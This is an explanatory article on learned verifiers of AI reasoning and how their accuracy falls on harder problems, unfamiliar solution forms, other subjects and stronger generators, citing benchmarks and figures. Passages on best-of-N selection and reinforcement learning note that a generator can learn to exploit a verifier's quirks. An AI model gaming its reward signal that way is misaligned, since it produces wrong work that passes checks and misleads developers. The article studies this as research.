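# Learned verifiers of AI reasoning under distribution shift

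## What is a learned verifier, and what counts as distribution shift?

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether another model's reasoning is correct. The other model, called the generator, is usually a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can work through a mathematics problem in written steps. Developers use a verifier to choose among several of the generator's solutions, or to reward the generator during training. They also hope to use verifiers on work that has no answer key, where a reliable verifier would be most useful.

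A learned verifier is trained on problems, attempted solutions, and labels showing which attempts are right. Distribution shift is a difference between these training examples and the problems and solutions the verifier later judges. Some shift is almost unavoidable because verifiers are needed for solutions that haven't been labeled.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

A grader with an answer key can compare final answers and ignore the reasoning, but a proof has no final answer to compare. When AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts graded their proofs step by step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts cannot audit every solution a model writes during training. Its own benchmark took more than 500 hours of human labour for 200 solutions.

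Even when an answer key exists, a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts marked the first error in solutions by twelve openly available models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems). The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models of 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well make such errors less often. The trend still matters for any verifier that learns from final answers, because a right answer is weaker evidence of correct steps on harder problems.

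### One wrong solution, three kinds of verifier

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month and signs up for streaming instead. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but he saves 20% by bundling them. The bundle costs 80% of 20 dollars, or 16, so Tim pays 26 dollars in total and saves 34. The generator missed the word "each" and priced the bundle at 80% of 10 dollars, or 8. The rest of its arithmetic was correct, but because of that mistake it got a total of 18 dollars and a saving of 42.

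An outcome verifier gives one score or verdict to the whole solution. The baseline that Zhang and colleagues trained is also discriminative, meaning that it outputs a score directly, with no written reasoning. It reads the problem and the solution and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. For Tim's bill, it returned 0.999.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Zhang and colleagues ran no PRM on this case, so the scores here are invented. Suppose a PRM gives 0.98 to the opening step, 0.10 to the step that prices the bundle at 8 dollars, and 0.60 to each of the two steps that build on it. To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine these scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them to represent the probability that every step is correct, which is about 0.035 here. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and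 colleagues, 2023) uses the lowest score, 0.10. Either way the solution ranks low, and the step scores also show where the mistake is.

A generative verifier writes out its own reasoning before giving a verdict. On Tim's bill, Zhang and colleagues' verifier went through the solution line by line, recomputed the bundle as 16 dollars, marked the step incorrect and ended with "No". Its score is the probability of the word "Yes" at the end, averaged over separately sampled chains of reasoning (32 by default). For this solution, the score was 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues use the example to promote their method, and it shows how the verifier works, but it isn't evidence of how often either verifier errs.

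These categories overlap. "Outcome" and "process" describe what a verifier scores, while "discriminative" and "generative" describe how it produces the score. *VeriGate* (2026) lists both discriminative and generative PRMs.

### Where the training labels come from

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method that later outcome verifiers followed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the answer key. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. This labelling needs no human grader, but it counts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning as correct, as they acknowledge. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares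 outcome labels with labels on individual steps, and recommends outcome labels mainly where a reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists.

Lightman and colleagues showed people solutions to MATH problems and had them mark each step positive, negative or neutral, nearly always stopping at the first negative one. Later mistakes therefore mostly go unlabeled, but when a solution has no easily checked answer, deciding whether it is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A single generator, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote all of the solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, puts the share of these human labels with errors at about 20%.

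Because human labels are expensive, Wang and colleagues replaced them with sampling. They had a model continue the solution from each step to a final answer eight times, and labelled the step good if at least one continuation reached the right answer. The label therefore measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, so an incorrect step can be labelled good. In Tim's case, the faulty step would be labelled good if one continuation went back, took account of the word "each" and repriced the bundle. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs in a formal language, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only natural-language proofs.

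A generative verifier's training data must include written critiques. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write critiques of GSM8K solutions and kept the ones that ended in the right verdict. That filter is weak on its own, because a model that guesses the verdict passes half the time. So they also gave the model a reference solution to compare against, and withheld it when they trained the verifier.

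### Checks that need no training

Many checks need no learned model. A rule checker compares a final answer with the correct one, either as a string or with software that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Unit tests run a program on inputs with known outputs. A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a formal proof follows by the rules of its logic. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching for one question-answering set, an equivalence checker for mathematics and test cases for code. For question sets such as medical exams, it uses a language model as judge, with the correct answer in the prompt.

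Fixed checks make errors too. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule checkers on mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7 to 14% of right ones on average, usually because of notation or format. On general-science questions they reject 42 to 65% of right ones. Unit tests tend to accept wrong programs instead. When researchers expanded the tests of a well-known coding benchmark 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

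A rule can also fail under distribution shift, but unlike with a learned verifier, an engineer can read the rule, find the case it mishandles and repair it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes verifiers by whether a property is "checked rather than predicted", and describes PRMs as opaque and open to gaming because they predict.

Some learned verifiers fall between the two. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare a response with a reference answer, so it doesn't have to work out the answer itself. They left proofs and open-ended problems out of their test set. Reference-free verification, in which the model sees only the problem and the solution, is harder.

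### Selection and reward

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N, which samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100 and found that a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once. However good the verifier is, best-of-N fails when all N solutions are wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the coverage, which is the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples.

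Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) goes further and changes the generator. The generator writes a group of solutions to a problem, an automatic check gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In the common variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, each solution's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the check accepts two of eight solutions, the accepted ones get a weight of about +1.7 and the rejected ones about −0.6. If one of the accepted solutions is wrong, it gets the same +1.7 as the right one. The check is usually a rule or a test suite, but where neither exists, developers can use a learned verifier, whose errors then affect the rewards.

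### Measuring a verifier

Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects solutions. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. A wrong solution that it accepts is a false positive. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is easy to misread because it weights the two rates by how often the generator is right or wrong. The table compares three hypothetical verifiers on a generator that is right 80% of the time.

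| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Lenient | 98% | 14% | 81% | 56% | 24.5% | 82% |
| Strict | 75% | 90% | 78% | 82.5% | 82% | 97% |

The strict verifier ranks last by plain accuracy, behind one that does no checking. Balanced accuracy, the arithmetic mean of TPR and TNR, corrects this ranking. The harmonic mean, 2·TPR·TNR / (TPR + TNR), penalizes a low rate more heavily because it approaches zero when either rate does.

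Zheng and colleagues call the harmonic mean the F1 score. Pandit and colleagues call it Balanced F1, as does *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), which applies it to whole proofs. The F1 score in statistics textbooks instead combines TPR with the share of accepted items that are correct. On ProcessBench, a verifier gets credit for a wrong solution only if it names the earliest wrong step, so the score is stricter than one based on TNR.

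The lenient row is close to a real case. In Hard2Verify, 58% of the steps are correct, so a verifier that accepts every step has a plain accuracy of 58%. On those steps, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a harmonic mean of 24.7%, which together imply rates of roughly 98% and 14%. The 98% must be the TPR and the 14% the TNR, since Pandit and colleagues report that weak verifiers mark nearly every step correct.

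For someone deciding whether to rely on an accepted solution, the last column matters most. Let *p* be the generator's accuracy. Out of all solutions, a share *p*·TPR is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is therefore

*p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR)).

This share exceeds *p*, making acceptance evidence that a solution is correct, only if TPR is larger than 1 − TNR, which is the same as a balanced accuracy above 50%. The share also depends heavily on how often the generator is correct. If the strict verifier's TPR stays at 75% and its TNR at 90% while the problems get harder, the share of accepted solutions that are correct falls from 97% at *p* = 0.8 to 65% at *p* = 0.2 and 28% at *p* = 0.05. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes this share separately for each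 problem and then averages, so its figures may differ from those given by the pooled formula.

### Four ways the inputs can move

In practice the two rates do change. Write *x* for a problem and *y* for a solution. A verifier's training pairs follow a distribution

*D*train(*x*, *y*) = *P*train(*x*) · *G*train(*y* | *x*),

in which *P* describes the choice of problems and *G* the generator that solves them. For Cobbe and colleagues, *P* was GSM8K and *G* was one fine-tuned GPT-3 model. In deployment both factors may differ, giving *D*deploy(*x*, *y*). The standard of correctness is a third object, a function *c*(*x*, *y*) that equals 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise, and it does not move. Tim's bundle costs 16 dollars whoever does the sum. A verifier is an approximation to *c*, fitted where *D*train supplies examples, and nothing in the fitting forces it to agree with *c* elsewhere.

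In practice, *c* varies between datasets. Lightman and colleagues label steps only up to the first error, Wang and colleagues label a step by its potential to lead to the correct final answer, and Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake or relies on a result without proper justification. A drop in score between two benchmarks can therefore reflect both a change of inputs, which is distribution shift, and a change of grading rule, which is not.

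The most familiar shift is to harder or differently written problems, which changes *P*. For example, Zhang and colleagues gave their two verifiers, both trained only on grade-school problems, a MATH solution with an algebra error. The discriminative verifier scored it 0.827. The generative verifier found the error, but its averaged score was 0.438, a much less decisive rejection than the 0.0015 for Tim's bill.

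Changing the subject also changes *P*, but in a different way from making the problems harder. A step in a chemistry solution can be correct algebra but wrong chemistry, and a verifier trained on mathematics may have learned nothing that helps it detect the chemistry error. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on recent physics and chemistry exams, which they describe as a modest amount of shift.

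The generator can also change while the problems stay the same, which shifts *G* but not *P*. Cobbe and colleagues found early hints that this might matter. Their verifiers did slightly better when initialized from the generator's own weights, presumably because that helped them process that generator's text. Small verifiers also worked surprisingly well on large generators' solutions, and the researchers suspected that the verifiers were using coarse heuristics to distinguish between a given generator's solutions. There is no reason to expect such heuristics to work on a different generator, and Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose TNR fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as generators grew stronger.

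The remaining shift comes from selecting solutions, or training a generator, to score well with the verifier. Here the verifier itself causes the shift. Best-of-N shows how. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of the generator's solutions to a problem that score below *y*. Leaving ties aside, the solution that best-of-N returns follows the distribution

*N* · *F*(*y*)^(*N*−1) · *G*(*y* | *x*).

With *N* = 100, a solution that outscores 99.9% of the others becomes about 90 times as likely to appear as in the generator's raw output, while a solution with a middling score almost never appears. Correctness affects this expression only through the verifier's score. If a rare kind of wrong solution scores very high, selection makes it much more common, so a verifier that is accurate on typical solutions can be poor on the ones that reach the user. Training a generator against the score has a similar but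 lasting effect, because the generator learns to produce such solutions. *VeriGate* warns that a generator can exploit systematic quirks of a PRM in this way.

More varied training data is an obvious way to handle new problems, subjects and generators, since none of these depends on what the verifier has learned, whereas selection pressure does. When Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, they retrained their PRM between ten rounds of labelling. In each round they showed people the wrong solutions that the current PRM scored highest, and those solutions changed with every retraining.

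## How much accuracy do verifiers lose on harder problems, unfamiliar solutions and other subjects?

A verifier can lose more than half its score on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a PRM that Alibaba's Qwen team released in early 2025, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best result on that benchmark at the time. Later that year, Pandit and colleagues tested it on the same task using Hard2Verify, and it scored 37.3. The task is to identify the first wrong step of a solution or report that every step is correct, and the score is again the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR.

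### Olympiad proofs

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems released in 2024 or later from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Three frontier models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote solutions divided into steps. The researchers discarded solutions that were degenerate or badly divided, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, which typically require a proof, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

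A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, then graded every step. Grading took 90 minutes per solution on average, and three rounds of review followed. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout, including four of the 72 written by Claude Sonnet 4.

On this set, the researchers ran six PRMs and 23 general language models prompted to act as generative verifiers. The table shows a selection of these 29 verifiers.

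| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (TPR) | Wrong solutions with first error located (TNR) | Score | Wrong solutions rejected at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 | 93.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.6% | 49.4% | 60.6 | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5 | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% | 25.9% | 39.3 | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.6% | 28.0% | 37.3 | 78.0% |
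| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 12.0% | 21.3 | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 16.5% |

For the generative verifiers, the last column comes from a separate run in which the prompt asked for a verdict on every step.

The weakest generative verifiers fail by accepting nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify it located the first error in only two of 158 wrong solutions. Somewhat better verifiers also accept steps with gaps in their reasoning. On one olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equality held at a single point, then treated it as an identity between polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model from ByteDance, marked the step correct without mentioning the gap.

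The Qwen PRM, by contrast, rejects 78% of wrong solutions but flags the wrong step in most of them, and it also rejects 44% of correct solutions. Its harmonic mean is 37.3 if it has to locate the mistake and 64.9 if it only has to judge whether the whole proof is correct.

The PRM's rates fit 10 of 18 correct solutions accepted and 23 of 82 first errors located, which suggests that Pandit and colleagues scored it on half of the set. With only 18 correct solutions, the true TPR could plausibly lie anywhere from about 34% to 75%. Across that range, the harmonic mean would stay between about 31 and 41, because the low TNR limits it.

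Pandit and colleagues also say the PRM performs well below random guessing, which they assume has a TPR and TNR of 50% each. That baseline suits accept-or-reject verdicts, but this task also requires finding the first error. The solutions average about nine steps, so a verifier that flipped a coin to accept or reject each solution, then picked a step at random in those it rejected, would find the first error in about 5% of wrong solutions and score about 10. The PRM scores much higher than that.

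Verifiers' scores also depend on prompts and settings. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first rejected step as the answer, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and gpt-oss-20B's from 45.3 to 57.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning helped the models they tried it on. Moving gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort raised its harmonic mean over individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6, whereas a majority vote over many short checks by gpt-oss-20B gained almost nothing. A ten-point gap between two verifiers on this benchmark may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the models.

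### What else changed besides difficulty

The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 has several possible causes, because the two benchmarks differ in almost everything but the task. The newer benchmark has harder problems, and its solutions come from frontier models of 2025 rather than openly available models of 2024 and earlier. Its problems mostly require proofs instead of short answers, and its graders followed a competition standard that counts a claim without adequate support as an error. That standard may hurt PRMs in particular, because many of them were trained on labels based on a step's potential to lead to the right final answer. Pandit and colleagues didn't regrade ProcessBench by the stricter standard or run its older generators on the new problems, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed.

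ProcessBench allows a narrower comparison because its four subsets range from grade-school to olympiad problems but share the same pool of generators and grading rule. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for each subset and for Hard2Verify.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3 | 61.8 | 48.6 | 43.6 | 8.4 |
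| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.2 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7 | 68.6 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 22.4 |

Llama-3.3-70B loses 37 points between grade-school and olympiad problems, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller but newer model, loses only 8. Almost all of Llama's loss is in TNR, which falls from 68.6% on GSM8K to 29.0% on Omni-MATH and 4.4% on Hard2Verify, while its TPR never drops below 88%. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of problem difficulty. The wrong solutions to easy problems probably come mostly from the weaker generators in the pool, and *Variation in Verification* links TNR mainly to generator strength and TPR to problem difficulty.

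Qwen3-8B loses another 40 points on Hard2Verify, even though Zhou and colleagues let it reason at length there and not on ProcessBench. The newest olympiad problems may be much harder for a verifier than those in Omni-MATH. But the stronger generators and stricter grading seem at least as likely to explain a good part of the drop, because difficulty alone lowered this model's score so little within ProcessBench.

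### Leniency as a bias

The verifier misses some errors that it is able to find. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a solution simplifies (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44, when the right result is *x* + 59. Qwen3-8B repeated the faulty arithmetic and approved the solution. The researchers suspected that the model leaned toward a verdict before it wrote the paragraph meant to justify it.

To test this, they had a verifier check each of 500 wrong solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions that it accepted in some runs and correctly rejected in others. They recorded the verifier's internal activations just before it discussed the faulty step, and subtracted the average for acceptances from the average for rejections. Adding this difference to the activations while the verifier checked new solutions made it stricter. At the best setting on ProcessBench's MATH subset, it approved a third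 fewer flawed solutions. Its written reasoning also changed, and in the example above it now did the sum and reported the error.

The same steering makes a verifier reject more correct solutions, so Zhou and colleagues added a small classifier that estimates whether a solution is correct and chooses the steering direction. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-20B at low reasoning effort scored 31.4. Further training on 2.5 million evaluation examples, which produced FARE-20B, raised the score to 41.5, and steering with the classifier raised it to 51.1. Bias therefore explains some of the weakness on hard proofs, but the best TNR after training and steering was only 37.3%, so the verifier still missed most errors.

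Prompting the verifier to be stricter is a cruder remedy. On Hard2Verify, telling Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised its TNR from 12.8% to 18.0% but cut its TPR from 94.0% to 78.6%. Zhou and colleagues also found that prompts tuned for one benchmark didn't transfer well to the other, so distribution shift can affect prompts too.

### Models of 2026

Newer models find most errors in the same olympiad proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This found around 90% of the wrong steps. GPT-5 had found 78.7% in a single run in Pandit and colleagues' test. Using eight runs this way will raise both the share of errors found and the number of false alarms, so the two figures don't directly measure progress between the models.

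Barkallah and colleagues' method has a model rewrite the proof as self-contained parts, each with its premises and conclusion, and then checks each part separately. On Hard2Verify it found about as many errors as the plain prompt and raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

Errors in research mathematics remain harder to catch. The same researchers collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a specific lemma, theorem or proposition. These papers contained 109 known errors, and GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs with either method. It also flagged several other places per paper, some of which may be real mistakes that the authors never disclosed.

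A smaller test avoids that problem. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research and then refereed the proofs that AI systems wrote. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, containing 24 errors, and had GPT-5.5 check them at high reasoning effort with web search. The model got credit for an error only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong. In a single run, it found 54% of the errors with a plain prompt and 66% with their method. About three quarters of its objections were right in both cases. Sixteen proofs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Still, GPT-5.5 missed at least a third of the errors here, although it is stronger than the model that caught nine in ten errors in olympiad proofs.

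### Learning from easy problems

Earlier results on harder problems were more encouraging. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues trained verifiers on the easier levels of MATH and used them on the harder levels. The verifiers improved the generator's results on the harder levels, both when they chose among its solutions and when they supplied the reward for training it, even though no human had labelled solutions to those problems.

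This doesn't contradict the results on Hard2Verify. The hard levels of MATH come from the same competitions as the easy ones, have short answers and follow the same conventions. Choosing among solutions also tolerates more verifier error than finding the first mistake does. The verifier only has to score a correct solution above the wrong ones, so scoring them all too high does no harm. Sun and colleagues showed that a verifier can be useful on problems somewhat harder than those it was trained on. Their experiment doesn't show how much harder the problems can get, and the models they used are now several generations old.

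### Valid solutions in an unfamiliar form

Difficult proofs made weak verifiers too lenient, but unfamiliar algebra can make verifiers too strict. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested verifiers on linear equations of the form *ax* + *b* = *cx* + *d*, with whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10. For 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5, the usual solution subtracts 2*x* from both sides to get 2*x* + 7 = −5, then 2*x* = −12 and *x* = −6. A valid but non-standard solution might first double both sides unnecessarily to get 8*x* + 14 = 4*x* − 10, then 4*x* = −24 and *x* = −6.

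The benchmark has six such detours. Four, such as adding the same term to both sides, keep the equation equivalent. The other two, squaring both sides and multiplying by an expression that contains *x*, can introduce false roots, so they count as valid only if the solution checks every candidate root in the original equation.

Mazdarani and Toxtli tested three open models as verifiers on 1,080 standard solutions and 1,080 non-standard ones. A program wrote each solution to be correct, to contain an error that leads to a wrong answer, or to contain an error but still end with the right answer. The labels came from exact arithmetic. The models had to report whether the final answer was right, whether all the steps were valid, and which step was the first wrong one.

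| Verifier | Valid standard solutions accepted | Valid non-standard solutions accepted | Invalid non-standard solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 98.3% | 24.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 16.1% | 29.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92.2% | 14.7% | 12.2% |

The last column averages the two kinds of invalid solution. On the non-standard set, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-14B accepted invalid solutions more often than valid ones, so their approval was evidence that a solution was invalid. Phi-4-Reasoning accepted valid and invalid solutions at nearly the same rate. All three models did well on standard solutions.

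The unfamiliar steps also made judgments about the final answer less accurate, although anyone can check that answer by putting *x* = −6 into the original equation. When a solution contained an error but ended with the right answer, gpt-oss-20B recognised the answer as right 96.7% of the time if the solution's form was standard and 67.8% if it wasn't.

The effect may be smaller than these results suggest. In Pandit and colleagues' step-by-step test, gpt-oss-20B accepted 90.5% of the fully correct olympiad solutions, so it seems unlikely that the same model would recognise only a quarter of correct solutions to linear equations just because they included a step that doubled both sides. The low score may partly reflect the test's format, which presented solutions as lists of equations without explanation, required answers in a rigid format and counted malformed answers as errors.

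In a follow-up test, Mazdarani and Toxtli sampled seven answers per solution and took a majority vote on each of the three questions. On valid non-standard solutions, gpt-oss-20B then reported no wrong step in 95.8% of cases but labeled the steps valid in only 18.6%. These answers contradict each other, so some of the measured rejection may come from the answer format or the vote counting rather than from how the model judged the algebra. The models do seem to reject valid steps for being unusual, but the benchmark probably overstates how often.

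Mazdarani and Toxtli then tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning each model on 27,000 labelled solutions, two thirds of them non-standard. Separately, they fine-tuned each model on 4,000 examples with explanations rewritten by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often each version correctly judged whether all the steps were valid, across the whole non-standard set.

| Verifier | Before training | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on rewritten explanations |
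|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 54.1% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.7% | 77.9% | 41.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 63.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% |

Phi-4-Reasoning trained on rewritten explanations was the one clear success, and its accuracy on standard solutions also rose slightly, from 96.1% to 98.3%. For other models, training often reduced one kind of error but increased another. After training on the rewritten explanations, Qwen3-14B accepted 86% of valid non-standard solutions but rejected only 29% of non-standard solutions with a wrong answer and 11% of those with a hidden error. Gpt-oss-20B improved overall, but its accuracy on standard solutions fell from 98.2% to 89.6%.

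Each of these results comes from a single training run. The training and test sets also share six detours, so even Phi-4-Reasoning may have learned to tolerate those particular detours. A test with a detour absent from training would show whether it had learned to check validity in general, and Mazdarani and Toxtli list this as future work.

### Other subjects

Most PRMs are trained on mathematics, and their skill carries over poorly to some other fields. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) found that mathematics-trained PRMs helped little in subjects such as law. The paper's own PRM, trained on synthetic reasoning from many subjects, gave more consistent gains. This suggests that the training data is a large part of the problem, but it is little evidence of how well the new PRM would work in subjects it wasn't trained on.

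Transfer in the other direction is also weak. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM trained on artificial symbolic problems and tested on the mathematics in ProcessBench. The model scored 4.1 before this training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples, and 19.2 after training on 20,000. Some skill at checking steps carries over, but the result is far below the 78.3 of a PRM trained directly on mathematics.

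A verifier held up better in an early exam test by Lightman and colleagues. Their PRM, trained on MATH problems, chose among solutions to recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. It still chose better than an outcome verifier or a majority vote, which they took as a sign that it tolerates a modest shift. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) cites the same experiment as showing that performance falls under shift. Both readings are possible, because the share of correct answers depends on how hard each exam is for the generator as well as on how well the verifier chooses. The exams also rely heavily on calculation, which is close to what the PRM had learned, so they are a much smaller shift than law.

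A verifier given a reference answer only has to compare two answers, which might make it less sensitive to a change of subject. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nearly 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B answered all of them, and experts labelled whether each response matched the reference. The table compares xVerify-8B, trained specifically for this task, with the general model Qwen3-14B. Both read the whole response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens.

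| Subject | xVerify-8B accuracy | xVerify-8B TPR | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.6% | 55.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Physics | 92.6% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Chemistry | 96.3% | 96.5% | 92.6% | 95.9% |
| Biology | 89.2% | 91.1% | 84.3% | 92.9% |

Mathematics is the hardest of the four. The trained verifier rejects 44% of correct mathematical answers, probably because one answer can take many forms. A formula may be factored, expanded or solved for a different variable, while a chemical compound has a few accepted names. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that specialised verifiers are precise but handle the variety of correct answers poorly.

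Plain accuracy hides much of this, because a verifier can score fairly well by rejecting often when most responses are wrong. This was the case in mathematics, where an accuracy of 81.6% with a TPR of 55.8% is possible only if at most 42% of the responses were correct. The mix of correct and wrong responses may also differ between subjects, so TPR is the safer column to compare.

The benchmark is a limited test of subject knowledge because the verifier only has to judge whether two answers agree, not whether a claim about chemistry is true. Comparing answers is the part of verification that should transfer most easily between subjects, but the gap between subjects still reaches 40 points for the specialised verifier.

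### Lost accuracy and misplaced confidence

A distribution shift can make a verifier's judgments worse, or it can make its scores misleading while leaving its judgments intact. In 2023, LeVine and colleagues measured these two effects separately in a reward model, which is similar to an outcome verifier but scores how good a response is rather than whether it is correct. The model's task was to score two summaries of a text and give the higher score to the one people preferred. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its own choice, which is calculated from the difference between the two scores.

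Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: among choices made with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. To measure it, LeVine and colleagues sorted the choices into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · |confidence(*m*) − accuracy(*m*)|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of choices in bin *m* and *n* the total. Lower is better. For a natural shift, they translated the English texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

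| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's accuracy advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time. Translating the source texts removed about 9%, and calibration improved slightly. In the previous section's terms, changing the solutions reduced accuracy more than changing the problems did. However, this was one small model judging summaries, and a translated summary differs from an unfamiliar proof.

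LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, which let them increase the shift gradually. With a few changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original data. But by then it was close to guessing, so good calibration on strange inputs doesn't show that a verifier is still accurate.

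A shift that changes a verifier's scores but not its ranking of solutions is easier to repair. If all the scores rise by the same amount, best-of-N will still pick the same solutions, but a fixed threshold will let more wrong ones through. A developer can correct this by choosing a new threshold on a few labelled examples of the new kind. If the verifier now ranks wrong solutions above correct ones, no threshold can separate them.

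The Qwen PRM's score of 37.3 on Hard2Verify looks more like a loss of accuracy. Pandit and colleagues tuned its threshold before scoring it, and its figures come from a half-sized sample, which suggests that they tuned it on the other half of Hard2Verify. If so, the threshold was already fitted to this benchmark, and the PRM still located the first error in only 28% of the wrong solutions.

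## Are the mistakes of stronger generators harder to catch?

Hard2Verify changed the problems, the grading standard and the generators all at once. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues compared generators on the same problems. On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

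### Fifteen models checking one another

The September 2025 study used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o, each as both a generator and a generative verifier. It took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language from 12 benchmarks. Each problem has an answer key, which the verifiers didn't see. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key, regardless of its reasoning.

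Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The verifiers then judged eight of them, four correct and four wrong where the samples allowed.

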